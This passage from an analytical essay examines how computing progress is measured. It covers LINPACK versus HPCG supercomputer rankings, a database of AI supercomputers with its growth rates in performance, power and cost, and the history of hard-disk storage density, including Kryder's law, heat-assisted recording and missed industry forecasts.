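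Neither HPCG nor LINPACK measures how useful a machine is. HPCG may be the better guide for a laboratory that mostly simulates fluids or structures, but it may understate a machine's speed for one that multiplies large dense matrices. Most real programs probably fall between the two, so useful speed has probably grown more slowly since 2020 than the LINPACK series implies.

### Machines missing from the list

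For several years before LineShine, China did not submit its largest machines. Morgan describes two of them and strongly suspects that there are others. OceanLight, in Qingdao, has a peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s and 41.9 million cores, and Tianhe-3, in Guangzhou, has a peak of 2.05 exaflop/s. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) could therefore call JUPITER the first certified exascale machine outside the United States while noting that China was known to have several exascale machines.

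The missing machines affect the three series differently. If OceanLight and Tianhe-3 achieved 80% of their peaks on LINPACK, as LineShine does, they would add 2.8 exaflop/s to the November 2026 sum and raise its growth since 2020 from 42% to 45% a year. The performance of the 500th machine would hardly change, because two additional entries would shift the ranking by only two places.

Counting unlisted Chinese machines would change the growth rate of the top-ranked machine from 2020 to 2026 only if one of them is faster than LineShine. At 80% of its peak, Tianhe-3 would reach 1.64 exaflop/s, less than El Capitan. But Tianhe-3 and OceanLight could have led some of the lists between those years, so the official series may give the wrong year for the first exaflop/s machine. LineShine entered the list in first place, and the series dates it by when it was submitted.

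Some American machines are missing too. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois kept Blue Waters off the list because of doubts about LINPACK. Supporters called it the fastest supercomputer on any university campus, but ffoulkes (2015) pointed out in *Benchmarks Schmenchmarks Big Iron Data and the November 2015 TOP500* that this claim was difficult to check without an agreed benchmark.

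The list also includes machines that do little scientific work. Morgan leaves out of his analysis most cloud and telecoms systems, which are on the list only because somebody ran LINPACK on them. A system from China Telecom's cloud service joined the list in November 2026. A count of the world's scientific supercomputers would therefore have to add some machines to the list and remove many others.

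### The case for keeping LINPACK

HPCwire's *Why the TOP500 Standstill Won't Last Forever* (2014) reports that the list's founders largely shared the doubts about LINPACK, and that Dongarra's work on HPCG was a response to those doubts. HPCwire expected HPCG to take a long time to become as prominent as LINPACK. Twelve years later, TOP500 publishes HPCG results but still ranks machines by LINPACK.

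The best reason to keep LINPACK as the benchmark is the length of its record. The top-ranked machine of 2026 is about 37 million times as fast as that of 1993, a Connection Machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and both speeds were measured by solving dense linear equations with 64-bit numbers. A new benchmark could not be run on most of the earlier machines, because their owners scrapped them long ago. Analysts would have to join the two series with a scaling factor, as Hennessy and Patterson do for SPEC. If they calculated the factor from machines that ran both tests, it would depend on which machines they used. For example, the ratio of HPCG to LINPACK performance differs by a factor of more than six between Fugaku and Aurora.

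According to *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022), the list's consistent records have allowed researchers to spot major changes in technology early, as well as to measure growth rates. By 2004, for instance, clusters of relatively cheap computers made up most of the new entries. In 1993 the machines ran a variety of custom operating systems, and by 2022 all 500 ran Linux.

LINPACK also scales well, because owners can choose a larger n as machines grow. But it doesn't measure speed on numbers stored in fewer bits, so a future machine could be much better than its predecessor at most of its users' work and still score lower.

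## A database of AI supercomputers since 2019

The companies that own the largest AI clusters rarely run LINPACK, because a run takes chips and engineers away from more profitable work. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues therefore compiled their own list from public reports for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They found that the performance of leading systems grew 154% a year between 2019 and early 2025, doubling every nine months. The TOP500's record grew about 50% a year over the same period.

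### What counts as an AI supercomputer

A system qualifies for the database if it uses chips suited to training AI models, stands on a single campus and has at least 1% of the performance of the largest AI supercomputer known when the system started operating. In March 2025 the largest was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Colossus had 200,000 NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips in Memphis, so a new system needed the equivalent of 2,000 H100s to qualify.

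Pilz and colleagues looked for candidates by searching Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" in consecutive 12-day windows. A language model extracted system names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, and people then checked the roughly 2,500 candidates. The researchers also used TOP500 entries, calculating chip counts by dividing the number of accelerator cores by the number of cores per chip.

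Many of the resulting entries were doubtful, and the analysis leaves these out:

| Step | Entries |
|---|---|
| Whole database | 825 |
| Too small, or otherwise outside the definition | −99 |
| Possible duplicates (more than a 25% chance) | −92 |
| Possibly spread over several sites | −36 |
| Less than likely to exist as described | −15 |
| Planned but not operating by March 2025 | −113 |
| Used in the analysis | 470 |

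The growth rates come from only the 57 of these 470 systems that started operating after the beginning of 2019 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time.

### Chip numbers times performance per chip

Performance here means the number of chips multiplied by each chip's advertised peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Summit, a US government machine that led in January 2019, had 27,648 NVIDIA V100s at 125 teraflop/s each, or 3.46 exaflop/s. Colossus had 200,000 chips at 990 teraflop/s each, or 198 exaflop/s.

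Pilz and colleagues had to estimate power and cost for most systems. For power, they multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to allow for other equipment in the servers, and then by a factor for cooling and electrical losses. For Colossus this gives

200,000 × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 megawatts

For hardware cost, they multiplied the price of the chips by about 1.7 to add servers and networking and subtract an assumed 15% discount. They expected the true cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases. An error that changes every system's estimate by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. For example, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) lowers the power multiplier from 2.03 to 1.82, which reduces the power estimates by 10% but barely changes their growth.

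| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 154% | 135–174% | 9 |
| Number of chips | 60% | 45–78% | 18 |
| Performance per chip | 60% | 49–71% | 18 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 92% | 76–111% | 13 |
| Power | 95% | 77–115% | 12 |
| Performance per watt | 34% | 25–43% | 28 |

Growth in performance is the product of growth in chip numbers and growth in performance per chip:

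1.60 × 1.60 = 2.56

This is very close to the measured 2.54, and more chips and better chips contributed about equally. Multiplying the growth in power use by the growth in energy efficiency gives a similar figure (1.95 × 1.34 = 2.61). The match is not exact because Pilz and colleagues fitted each rate separately and some systems lack power data. By the power and efficiency breakdown, about 70% of the doublings in performance came from using more electricity.

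The 60% growth per chip is much faster than the 36% a year that Epoch AI found for AI chips in general. Pilz and colleagues think this is because leading systems mostly use leading chips. Another likely reason is that the 36% excludes tensor cores, while the 125 teraflop/s for Summit's chips is a tensor-core speed.

### The record grew more slowly than the fitted line

Colossus in March 2025 was 57 times as fast as Summit in January 2019, which is growth of 93% a year. At 154% a year, performance would have grown more than 300-fold over that period.

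The difference comes from where the regression starts. Summit opened in 2018, so it is not one of the 57 systems. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above their trend line, but considered their data for those years too incomplete to use. The regression therefore begins with the new systems of 2019, which could enter the top ten despite being much smaller than Summit. The 154% figure fairly describes how fast new top-ten systems grew, but it overstates the growth of the largest known system.

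The record's growth rate depends almost entirely on Colossus. In June 2024 the fastest system in the database was a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s, only seven times as fast as Summit. If the series had ended there, the record would have grown 43% a year. Colossus then raised the record eightfold in nine months.

### Why the TOP500 grew more slowly

Pilz and colleagues compare their result with growth of 45% a year for the TOP500's fastest machine between 1994 and 2023, a figure they take from *Green HPC*. That figure must be too low, because it implies that the record rose about 50,000-fold in 29 years, when it actually rose several million-fold, or more than 70% a year. A fairer comparison between their database and the TOP500 uses the same years for both. Summit led both in January 2019, with 143.5 petaflop/s on LINPACK. By March 2025 El Capitan led the TOP500 with 1,742 petaflop/s, a 12-fold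 increase that implies growth of 50% a year.

Shorter number formats, theoretical peaks, private spending and the choice of period could explain the gap between the two lists. Microsoft's Eagle helps separate these factors because it uses H100s and has a LINPACK result. Its peak speed implies about 14,650 chips, and it reached 561 petaflop/s on LINPACK, or 38 teraflop/s per chip. At the same speed per chip, Colossus would reach about 7.7 exaflop/s, 53 times Summit's result. If xAI had submitted such a score, the TOP500's record would have grown 91% a year, almost as fast as the AI record.

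This estimate is probably somewhat high, since LINPACK gets harder to run efficiently as machines grow, but it suggests that lower-precision arithmetic and the use of theoretical peaks explain little of the difference between the two records up to 2025. NVIDIA's H100 is about eight times as fast as Summit's V100 in both 64-bit and lower-precision arithmetic. The main difference is that a company spent an estimated $7 billion on Colossus and did not submit it to the TOP500, while El Capitan cost about $600 million.

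Private spending could grow so fast partly because it started small. In 2019 the largest AI supercomputers were mostly government machines for science, and companies had only begun to build comparable ones. Hardware cost can't keep growing 92% a year for as long as the TOP500 has existed. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if this growth continued until 2030, the leading system would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect power to become the main constraint.

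Using theoretical peak performance affects the ranking of individual systems more than the growth rate. A cluster's peak includes the full performance of its chips even if the network between them is too slow for training a large model. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak than the H100, but Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that its software made it less useful for large-scale training. They assume that a typical training run achieves 40% of the peak.

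### When shorter numbers look like growth

The length of the numbers matters much more for other comparisons. Epoch AI found that chips are on average about 11 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. Its 8-bit figure for the H100 is 59 times, but this appears to include NVIDIA's doubling for skipped zeros. Without that doubling, the figure is about 30. Eagle is only 27% faster on LINPACK than Fugaku, which has no GPUs, but its 8-bit peak is almost seven times as high.

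Pilz and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using 16-bit speeds throughout. They also calculated growth from each system's highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits, so that a system counts at 16 bits before its chips support fast 8-bit arithmetic and at 8 bits afterwards. The effect is clearest for systems owned by companies:

| Leading company systems | Growth per year at 16 bits | Growth per year at the fastest length |
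|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 82% | 83% |
| Performance per chip | 50% | 65% |
| Performance | 169% | 200% |

The number of chips grows at the same rate in both columns, so the additional 31 percentage points come almost entirely from switching to shorter numbers. For all leading systems together, the switch barely changes total growth (155% instead of 154%) because it also changes which systems make the top ten. Growth in performance per chip rises to 77%, but growth in the number of chips falls to 46%.

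Whether to count the switch to shorter numbers as progress depends on when developers start using them. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) suggests that a series based on the fastest number format will record the gain several years too early. The H100 supported 8-bit numbers in 2022, when most developers still trained their models with 16-bit ones.

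### What companies choose to disclose

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their database covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes 43% of Meta's chips, none of Apple's, and less than 4% of the TPUs that Google designs for its own data centres. Companies publicise some large systems to attract customers and investors, and keep others secret from competitors.

The growth rates depend only on the top ten systems, so they are unaffected by poor coverage of small systems but can be distorted by the omission of a large one. The database missed at least one large system. In Epoch AI's newer data, a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, more than three times the size of the Meta cluster that was supposedly the largest two months earlier. Pilz and colleagues' data include Google chips equivalent to only about 25,000 H100s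 in total. Including Papillion raises the estimated growth rate of record performance between January 2019 and the summer of 2024 from 43% to 75% a year.

Undisclosed systems from the early years would have the opposite effect. If the leading systems of 2019 were twice as fast as those in the database, and the gap had closed steadily by 2025, the growth rate would fall from 154% to about 127%. That is below the confidence interval, which accounts for the scatter of the 57 known systems around the line but not for undisclosed systems.

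Data on training runs offer a partial check. The performance of leading company systems, measured at the numerical precision that gives the highest speed, tripled each year, and the duration of the largest training runs grew 1.4-fold a year. Together, these imply 4.2-fold annual growth in the computation used for the largest models, the same rate that a separate study of the models found. But the two sources overlap, since some systems are in the database only because a developer described a training run.

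Governments disclose much more than companies, so the data on public systems are probably more complete. The performance of leading public systems grew 90% a year (interval 60% to 120%), compared with 169% for company systems. Measured at the numerical precision that gives the highest performance, performance per chip grew slightly faster in public systems than in company ones, 75% compared with 65%. But the number of chips in public systems grew only 11% a year, with an interval that includes zero, so companies pulled ahead by buying more chips rather than better ones. Companies' share of total performance in the database rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and the true share is probably higher.

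### Satellite images and the 2026 record

Epoch AI renamed the database "GPU clusters" and now marks it as deprecated. Its successor covers data centres and relies much less on company announcements. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers look for sites in satellite images and permit documents, count the cooling units and fans, and estimate how much power the computers can use. They then infer the number of chips from that power and the types of chip the owner has been buying. They express 8-bit peak performance in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. Epoch AI estimates that the successor covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (interval 30% to 79%).

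| Date | Largest known site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted a regression to the ten records set since August 2024 and found that the record had grown 3.3-fold a year (230%), doubling every seven months. Simulations with random errors in sizes and dates gave growth of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The endpoint method gives 258% a year for August 2024 to late November 2026. A slightly earlier version of the database listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower the endpoint figure to 216%.

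Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power in a single data centre doubles every ten months, or grows 130% a year. The rest of the growth in performance, roughly 43% a year (3.3/2.3 ≈ 1.43), comes from better performance per watt. Increased power therefore still accounts for about 70% of the doublings in performance, the same share as in Pilz and colleagues' data.

The new database can extend the old record, with some caution. Both list Colossus with 200,000 H100s in early 2025, but the new database counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no network connects them. From Summit in January 2019 to Colossus 2 in November 2026, the record grew about 420-fold, or 115% a year. The new database's total capacity would be a poor measure of growth because the database's estimated coverage rose from 26% in March 2026 to 44% in September, which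 alone would raise the total by about 70%.

Planned sites need separate treatment in both databases. The planned systems that Pilz and colleagues excluded contain 920,000 H100s, more than the 830,000 in all the operating systems. Epoch AI's projections from June 2026 show that even near-term plans can be unreliable. By late November, three large sites, including Colossus 2, had reached their projected sizes. Prometheus was projected to have a million H100-equivalents by October but had 770,000. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was projected to reach 990,000 in mid-November but was not among the five largest sites, all of which had at least 769,000.

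In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the record stays at its November 2026 level until August 2027, its growth rate since August 2024 will fall from 258% a year to about 164%.

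## Disk storage density since 1956

Data centres need storage as well as chips, and most of the storage capacity that manufacturers ship is still on hard disks. In 2025 they shipped about 1,645 exabytes (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes) of disk and about 1,000 exabytes of flash memory, according to *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026). Records of disk density go back to 1956, and the growth rate since then has varied from about 100% a year to less than 5%.

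### Bits along a track and tracks across a disk

A hard drive stores data on spinning platters with a magnetic coating. A head just above the surface magnetises tiny patches along circular tracks. Areal density is the number of bits per inch of track times the number of tracks per inch. IBM's RAMAC of 1956 had 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, which gives 2,000 bits per square inch.

The Computer History Museum lists the IBM 3330, which shipped in 1971, at 4,040 bits per inch and 192 tracks per inch, or about 780,000 bits per square inch. Density had risen 390-fold in the 15 years since 1956, which is 49% a year.

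Between those two drives, bits per inch rose 40-fold and tracks per inch only about 10-fold. Later, tracks per inch grew faster. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026), a talk by a Seagate engineer, lists a bit as 803 nanometres wide and 80 long at 10 gigabits per square inch, and 21 wide and 10 long at 3 terabits per square inch. The width shrank 38-fold and the length 8-fold, so most of that increase in density came from narrower tracks.

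A drive reads data faster when bits sit closer together along a track, because more of them pass under the head in each rotation. Adding tracks doesn't increase this speed, since extra tracks take extra rotations to read, so a drive whose capacity grows mainly through added tracks takes longer and longer to read from end to end.

### Five changes of pace

| Year | Bits per square inch | Growth per year since previous row |
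|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 2,000 | – |
| 1971 | 780,000 | 49% |
| 1990 | about 100 million | 29% |
| 1999 | 4 billion | 51% |
| 2003 | about 70 billion | 105% |
| 2005 | 110 billion | 25% |
| 2015 | 1 trillion | 25% |

These values come from several publications, and some of the dates could be off by a year, but they agree fairly well with the rates that historians of the industry usually give. The museum gives annual growth as 50% up to 1971, about 25% for the next two decades, and 60% after that.

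The best-known chart of this history is by Edward Grochowski of IBM, who updated it for years. *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003) includes a version that plots IBM's drives on a logarithmic axis. It marks three slopes of 25%, 60% and 100% a year, and the inventions that came at each change in slope.

Early disk heads read data by induction, in which a magnetised patch moving past a coil produces a small voltage. Smaller patches produce weaker voltages. During the years of 25% growth, manufacturers mostly refined this design, for example by building the coil from thin films, much as chip makers build circuits.

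Storage density began growing 60% a year around 1991, with the introduction of the magnetoresistive head. This head contains a material whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, and it picks up a much stronger signal from a small bit than a coil does. Grochowski's 1999 article *Emerging Trends in Data Storage on Magnetic Hard Disk Drives* gives 4 gigabits per square inch as the highest density on sale, 40 times the 1990 figure.

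Giant magnetoresistive heads followed in the late 1990s, using layers a few atoms thick to get a larger change in resistance. A coating with two magnetic layers that point in opposite directions came next, which makes small bits more stable. Density was now doubling every year. Grochowski and Halem calculated that it had increased 35-million-fold since the RAMAC. They also wrote that growth "must surely slow", and it slowed almost immediately.

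The museum calculates average growth of 41% a year between the RAMAC and a 2015 drive with one terabit per square inch, and compares this to Moore's law. The arithmetic is right, but density didn't grow at close to 41% in any row of the table. The average also failed as a forecast, since ten more years at that rate would have produced more than 30 terabits per square inch by 2025, when the best drive had 2.1.

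The slowdown also barely changes the long-run average. With the RAMAC dated to 1956 (the museum's calculation uses 1957), the endpoint method gives growth of 40% a year from 1956 to 2015 and 35% a year from 1956 to 2025, although density only about doubled between 2015 and 2025.

### Kryder's law

In August 2005 a magazine profiled Mark Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer, under the headline "Kryder's Law". Many writers have since treated this as the name of a definite rule, but they disagree about what the rule is. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) defines it as a 1,000-fold increase every 10.5 years, while The Register (2014) defines it as density more than doubling every two years.

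The original article, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, puts density at around 100 million bits per square inch in 1990 and 110 billion in 2005, and describes this as a 1,000-fold increase "inside of a decade and a half". It does not state a law or include the 10.5-year figure.

The two periods give very different growth rates:

1,000^(1/10.5) − 1 ≈ 93% a year

1,000^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 58% a year

A 1,000-fold increase in 15 years is a doubling every 18 months, the rate that the article's subtitle calls "a snail's pace" next to the growth of disks. Over the full 49 years from the RAMAC to 2005, density doubled only every 23 months on average. Disks beat the 18-month rate for a few years around 2000 but no longer did by 2005.

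The next table starts from 110 gigabits per square inch in 2005 and applies each version of the law for twenty years.

| Version | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) | Terabits per square inch in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold in 10.5 years | 93% | 13 | 57,000 |
| 1,000-fold in 15 years | 58% | 18 | 1,100 |
| Doubling every two years | 41% | 24 | about 110 |
| Actual growth | 16% | 56 | 2.1 |

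At 57,000 terabits per square inch, each bit would be smaller than an atom.

In the article, Kryder forecast much slower growth than the law named after him. He expected 400 or 500 gigabits per square inch within four years and a terabit in about six, a growth rate of a little over 40% a year. Seagate announced its first drive with a terabit per square inch in April 2014, about three years later than he expected. His market forecasts were less accurate. He thought that small disks would displace flash memory cards and move into phones and cameras, but flash memory replaced small disks in most of the devices that already had them.

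### Why magnetic grains cannot keep shrinking

The coating on a platter consists of grains a few nanometres across that each behave like a tiny magnet. Each bit is stored in a patch of grains. Physics World gives the size of a patch as about 42 by 10 nanometres, or six to eight grains wide and two to three long, which makes 12 to 24 grains in total.

Smaller bits need smaller grains, because the border between two bits runs along the edges of grains and is always a little ragged. If an engineer halves the size of a bit without shrinking the grains, the ragged edge takes up a larger share of the bit and the head reads it less reliably.

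But heat makes atoms jostle, and from time to time it flips a grain. The average wait is roughly

time before a grain flips ≈ τ × e^(KV/kT)

Here V is the volume of the grain, K measures how strongly its material resists a change of direction, kT is the thermal energy at temperature T, and τ is about a billionth of a second. Because KV/kT is in the exponent, a modest change in volume makes an enormous difference:

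| KV/kT | Average time before a grain flips |
|---|---|
| 60 | 3.6 billion years |
| 40 | 7.5 years |
| 30 | 3 hours |

If a magnetic grain would keep its direction for billions of years, halving its volume reduces that time to a few hours. Even 7.5 years would be far too short, because a drive contains trillions of bits and can lose very few of them.

Manufacturers can compensate with a material that has a higher K, but such a material takes a stronger field to write, and the metal in the tip of the head limits how strong that field can be. Past a certain density, ordinary recording can't use a coating that has small enough grains, keeps its data and can still be written.

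One solution was perpendicular recording, which reached the market around 2006. The magnetisation points into or out of the platter instead of along it, which lets the head apply a stronger field. This method had nearly reached its limit by 2023, at about 1.2 terabits per square inch, according to the Computer History Museum's *2023*, an entry in its history of storage.

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) lets manufacturers use magnetic materials that would be impossible to write at room temperature. According to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*, a laser in the head heats a spot on the disk to more than 400 °C just before the head writes to it. The hot material resists much less, so an ordinary magnetic field can turn its grains. Once the spot cools, the grains become very hard to flip again.

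The principle was well understood long before anyone could sell a drive that used it. According to Tom's Hardware, it required glass platters, a new magnetic layer, new heads and changes to much of the drive's internal design. Toshiba and Western Digital chose less drastic methods, which use microwaves or an extra electric current to help the head write. These methods carried less risk but increased density more slowly.

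HAMR also has limits. Trantham explains that very small grains lose some of their magnetism and resistance to flipping. The temperature at which they can be flipped also varies more from grain to grain, so a heat pulse that allows one grain to flip may leave its neighbour fixed. Reading becomes harder too, because smaller sensors produce more noise.

### Forecasts for 2020 and 2025

Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, compared disks with 13 technologies that might replace them. Assuming that disk density would keep growing about 40% a year, they projected that a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40.

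*What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the same study, gives the capacity as 14 terabytes and says a typical drive of the time held 500 gigabytes. Starting from 500 gigabytes, 11 years of growth at 40% a year gives 20 terabytes. Reaching 14 terabytes would take 35% a year, and reaching 40 terabytes would take 49%. Fairly small differences in the assumed rate can therefore produce a nearly threefold difference in the projected capacity.

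Both figures were far too high. In 2012 the largest 2.5-inch drives held 750 gigabytes at roughly 0.5 terabits per square inch, according to HotHardware's *Seagate Reaches 1 Terabit Per Square Inch Milestone*. A 40-terabyte drive of the same design would need about 27 terabits per square inch, but Seagate put the theoretical limit of heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) at 5 to 10 terabits per square inch. The densest 2.5-inch drive that went on sale before 2020 stored 1.3 terabits per square inch, enough for about 2 terabytes on two platters.

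The Register pointed out the problem with the forecast in 2014, halfway through the forecast period. A 2.5-inch platter then typically held 500 gigabytes, and the forecast required 20 terabytes by 2020. Density would have had to grow 85% a year to reach that, but it was growing about 15%.

However, Kryder and Kim correctly concluded that disks would still be cheaper per terabyte than solid-state memory in 2020. The conclusion held because the margin was large to begin with. They were also too pessimistic about flash. They expected its cells to stop shrinking before 2020, which largely happened, but manufacturers began to stack them.

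In 2014 the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium, an industry group, published a road map to 2025. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) reports that the road map forecast density growth of 30% a year, leading to 10 terabits per square inch and 100-terabyte drives. From the starting density of 0.86 terabits per square inch, growth of 30% a year would give 15 terabits by 2025, and reaching 10 would take only 25% a year.

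Density actually grew about 9% a year from that starting point. The road map predicted that HAMR would be coming into wider use by 2017 and that a further technology, which stores each bit on its own island of material, would arrive at the beginning of the 2020s. HAMR drives began to ship in quantity only in early 2025, and drives using the further technology are still not on sale.

Seagate's plans slipped in much the same way:

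| Milestone | Earlier plan | Outcome, or plan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First HAMR drives | about 2009 | in quantity from early 2025 |
| 40 terabytes | 2023 | 2026 |
| 50 terabytes | 2026 | customer tests in late 2027 |
| 100 terabytes | 2025 | about 2032 |

The first date comes from a 2008 road map. DSHR's Blog (2013), by the storage researcher David Rosenthal, used it to argue that such road maps tend to be optimistic. The dates for 40 and 100 terabytes come from eTeknix's *Seagate Roadmap Reveals 100TB HAMR HDDs by 2025*. In AnandTech's later *Seagate's Roadmap*, Seagate promised 50 terabytes by 2026 and more than 100 after 2030.

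Forecasts that progress would stop were not much more accurate. Jimmy Zhu, who directed Carnegie Mellon's storage research centre, told Network Computing in 2008 that existing technology would reach "an absolute limit" within two or three years. That technology, perpendicular recording, was still improving slowly fifteen years later. Grochowski and Halem had noted in 2003 that every earlier limit proposed for magnetic recording had proved wrong.

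The disk industry's experience also bears on the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Disk makers, like chip makers, had a shared road map and strong competition, but they missed their density targets by a factor of almost five. A target can encourage companies to keep spending on a technology that works, but disk makers had one and still could not get HAMR to work by 2017.

### IBM's yearly survey

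The most useful recent data come from a survey that IBM engineers present at a Library of Congress meeting on storage. The engineers work on tape, which competes with disk, but they publish their method. They use public sources and record the highest density in any product shipped each year. They calculate price as an average, dividing the industry's revenue by the bits it sold, so the density and price figures describe different drives.

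The March 2026 edition, by Lauhoff and Shahidi, covers 2012 to 2025. The 2012 disk and flash values below are from Fontana (2012), in *Future Storage Landscape*, an early edition. The tape value is inferred from the published growth rate.

| Medium | Gigabits per square inch, 2012 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 550 | 18,600 | 31% |
| Disk | 730 | 2,130 | 8.5% |
| Tape (LTO) | about 2 | 20 | 19% |

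Density rose from 730 to 2,130 in 13 years, which is 8.6% a year by the endpoint method, so IBM's rate for disks appears to be an endpoint rate or very close to one. A chart in the same presentation shows about 11%, and *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) uses that figure for the period since about 2010. At 11%, density would have risen almost fourfold in those 13 years instead of less than threefold.

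Flash was less dense than disk in 2012 and is now almost nine times as dense, because manufacturers stack cells that each hold several bits. It still costs more per terabyte, because a square inch of chip costs far more to make than a square inch of platter.

Earlier editions show how the rates have moved. In 2017 Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn put growth over the previous eight years at 14% for disk, 33% for flash and 25% for tape. The 2025 edition, Lauhoff and Shahidi (2025), in *Data Storage Trends*, has 8% for disk since 2012 and compares each medium's record with its industry's road map:

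| Medium | Growth per year since 2012 | Growth per year in the road map |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | 33% | 43% |
| Disk | 8% | 15% |
| Tape | 27% | 28% |

Only the tape industry was planning to continue at the rate it had already achieved, but the rate for tape dropped to 19% in the 2026 edition. Most of the drop comes from a change of product. The 2025 summary ends with a cartridge for IBM's own drives at 26 gigabits per square inch, while the 2026 summary ends with LTO-10, a cartridge in a format shared by several companies, at 20 gigabits per square inch. The lower final figure therefore does not reflect a decline in tape density during 2025.

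Gardner (2022), in *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?*, concluded that the industry had made no substantial progress in disk density since 2015. He searched manufacturers' documents for the densities they had stopped advertising, and found 1,116 gigabits per square inch in a Toshiba drive from 2015, 1,307 in a Seagate drive from 2017, and only 1,146 and 1,131 in the largest Seagate and Western Digital drives of 2021.

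However, the two older drives were 2.5-inch models, while the 2021 drives were 3.5-inch models for data centres. Manufacturers had stopped developing 2.5-inch drives as laptops switched to flash. Total sales fell from 652 million drives in 2010 to 122 million in 2023, according to Lauhoff and Decad (2024). The drive with the record density in 2017 belonged to a product line that then died out, and data-centre drives took years to reach the same density.

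Gardner also noticed that the definition of density had shifted. Manufacturers used to publish the maximum density, measured in the part of the platter where bits are most tightly packed. Western Digital still publishes a maximum, but Seagate calls its figure an average. Factories now adjust each drive's layout to suit its particular heads and platters, so it isn't clear what a maximum would refer to.

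With Gardner's 2017 value added to IBM's series, density grew 12% a year from 2012 to 2017, less than 5% a year from 2017 to 2024, and 18% in 2025, when HAMR drives arrived in large numbers. Growth in 2025 was the fastest since the early 2010s, though one year isn't enough to establish a trend.

### More platters in the same box

Drive capacity kept growing, so buyers noticed the slowdown less than engineers did. Fontana had already explained in 2012 that if density grew only 20% a year, manufacturers could reach their capacity targets by adding platters. For example, a 3-terabyte drive with three platters could become a 5-terabyte drive with a fourth platter and 20% more density (3 × 4/3 × 1.2 = 4.8). An extra platter added $9 to the cost of the drive, with $3 for the disk and $3 for each of its two heads.

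Filling drives with helium made room for many more platters. Helium causes less drag than air, so the platters can be thinner and sit closer together. The drive must be sealed to keep the gas in, and its outside dimensions have to stay the same because data centres have millions of slots for 3.5-inch drives.

Between 2016 and 2021, the capacity of the largest drives doubled from 10 terabytes to 20. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that the number of platters had risen from seven to nine or ten. With ten platters, a 20-terabyte drive holds 2 terabytes per platter, 40% more than the 1.43 terabytes in 2016. For the drives that data centres buy, capacity per platter therefore grew about 7% a year, partly because the platters became slightly larger, even though Tom's Hardware reported that density had stayed near 1.1 terabits per square inch for several years.

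Over a longer period, platters and density contributed almost equally:

| Largest 3.5-inch drive | 2012 | 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (terabytes) | 3 | 44 | 21% |
| Platters | 3 | 10 | 9% |
| Terabytes per platter | 1 | 4.4 | 11% |

Estimating progress in magnetic recording from drive capacity would therefore give about twice the true rate. Chip makers similarly raised the number of transistors in each package by adding a second die.

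Drive makers have little room left to add platters. Western Digital already sells drives with 11, and the eleventh provided most of the capacity gain in its 32-terabyte model, according to TechSpot. Toshiba has shown a design with 12. Going from 10 to 12 platters gives a one-time capacity increase of 20%, about one year's growth at the rate in the table.

### The 44-terabyte drive and the laboratory

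In March 2026 Seagate (2026) announced that it was shipping drives of up to 44 terabytes in volume to two large cloud companies. These drives are the second generation of its HAMR drives and the largest on the market. No other customers could buy them yet, so a series that dates drives by general availability would place them later.

The figure of 44 terabytes also depends on shingled recording. A head can read a narrower track than it can write, so the drive writes each new track over part of the previous one. This fits more tracks on the platter. However, changing old data means rewriting the tracks that overlap it, and the computer's software has to allow for that. Without shingling, the same platters hold 40 terabytes. A growth rate that starts with a conventional drive and ends with a shingled one includes this 10% gain.

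Seagate now prefers to state density in terabytes per platter, which *What difference does areal density make?* recommends as the more intuitive measure, so the new drive's density has to be estimated for comparison with the older series. Seagate's 20-terabyte drive of 2021 stored 2 terabytes on each of its ten platters, at 1,146 gigabits per square inch. At the same ratio, the new drive's 4.4 terabytes per platter corresponds to about 2.5 terabits per square inch, 18% above IBM's value for 2025. Using this estimate would raise average growth since 2012 from 8.5% to about 9% a year.

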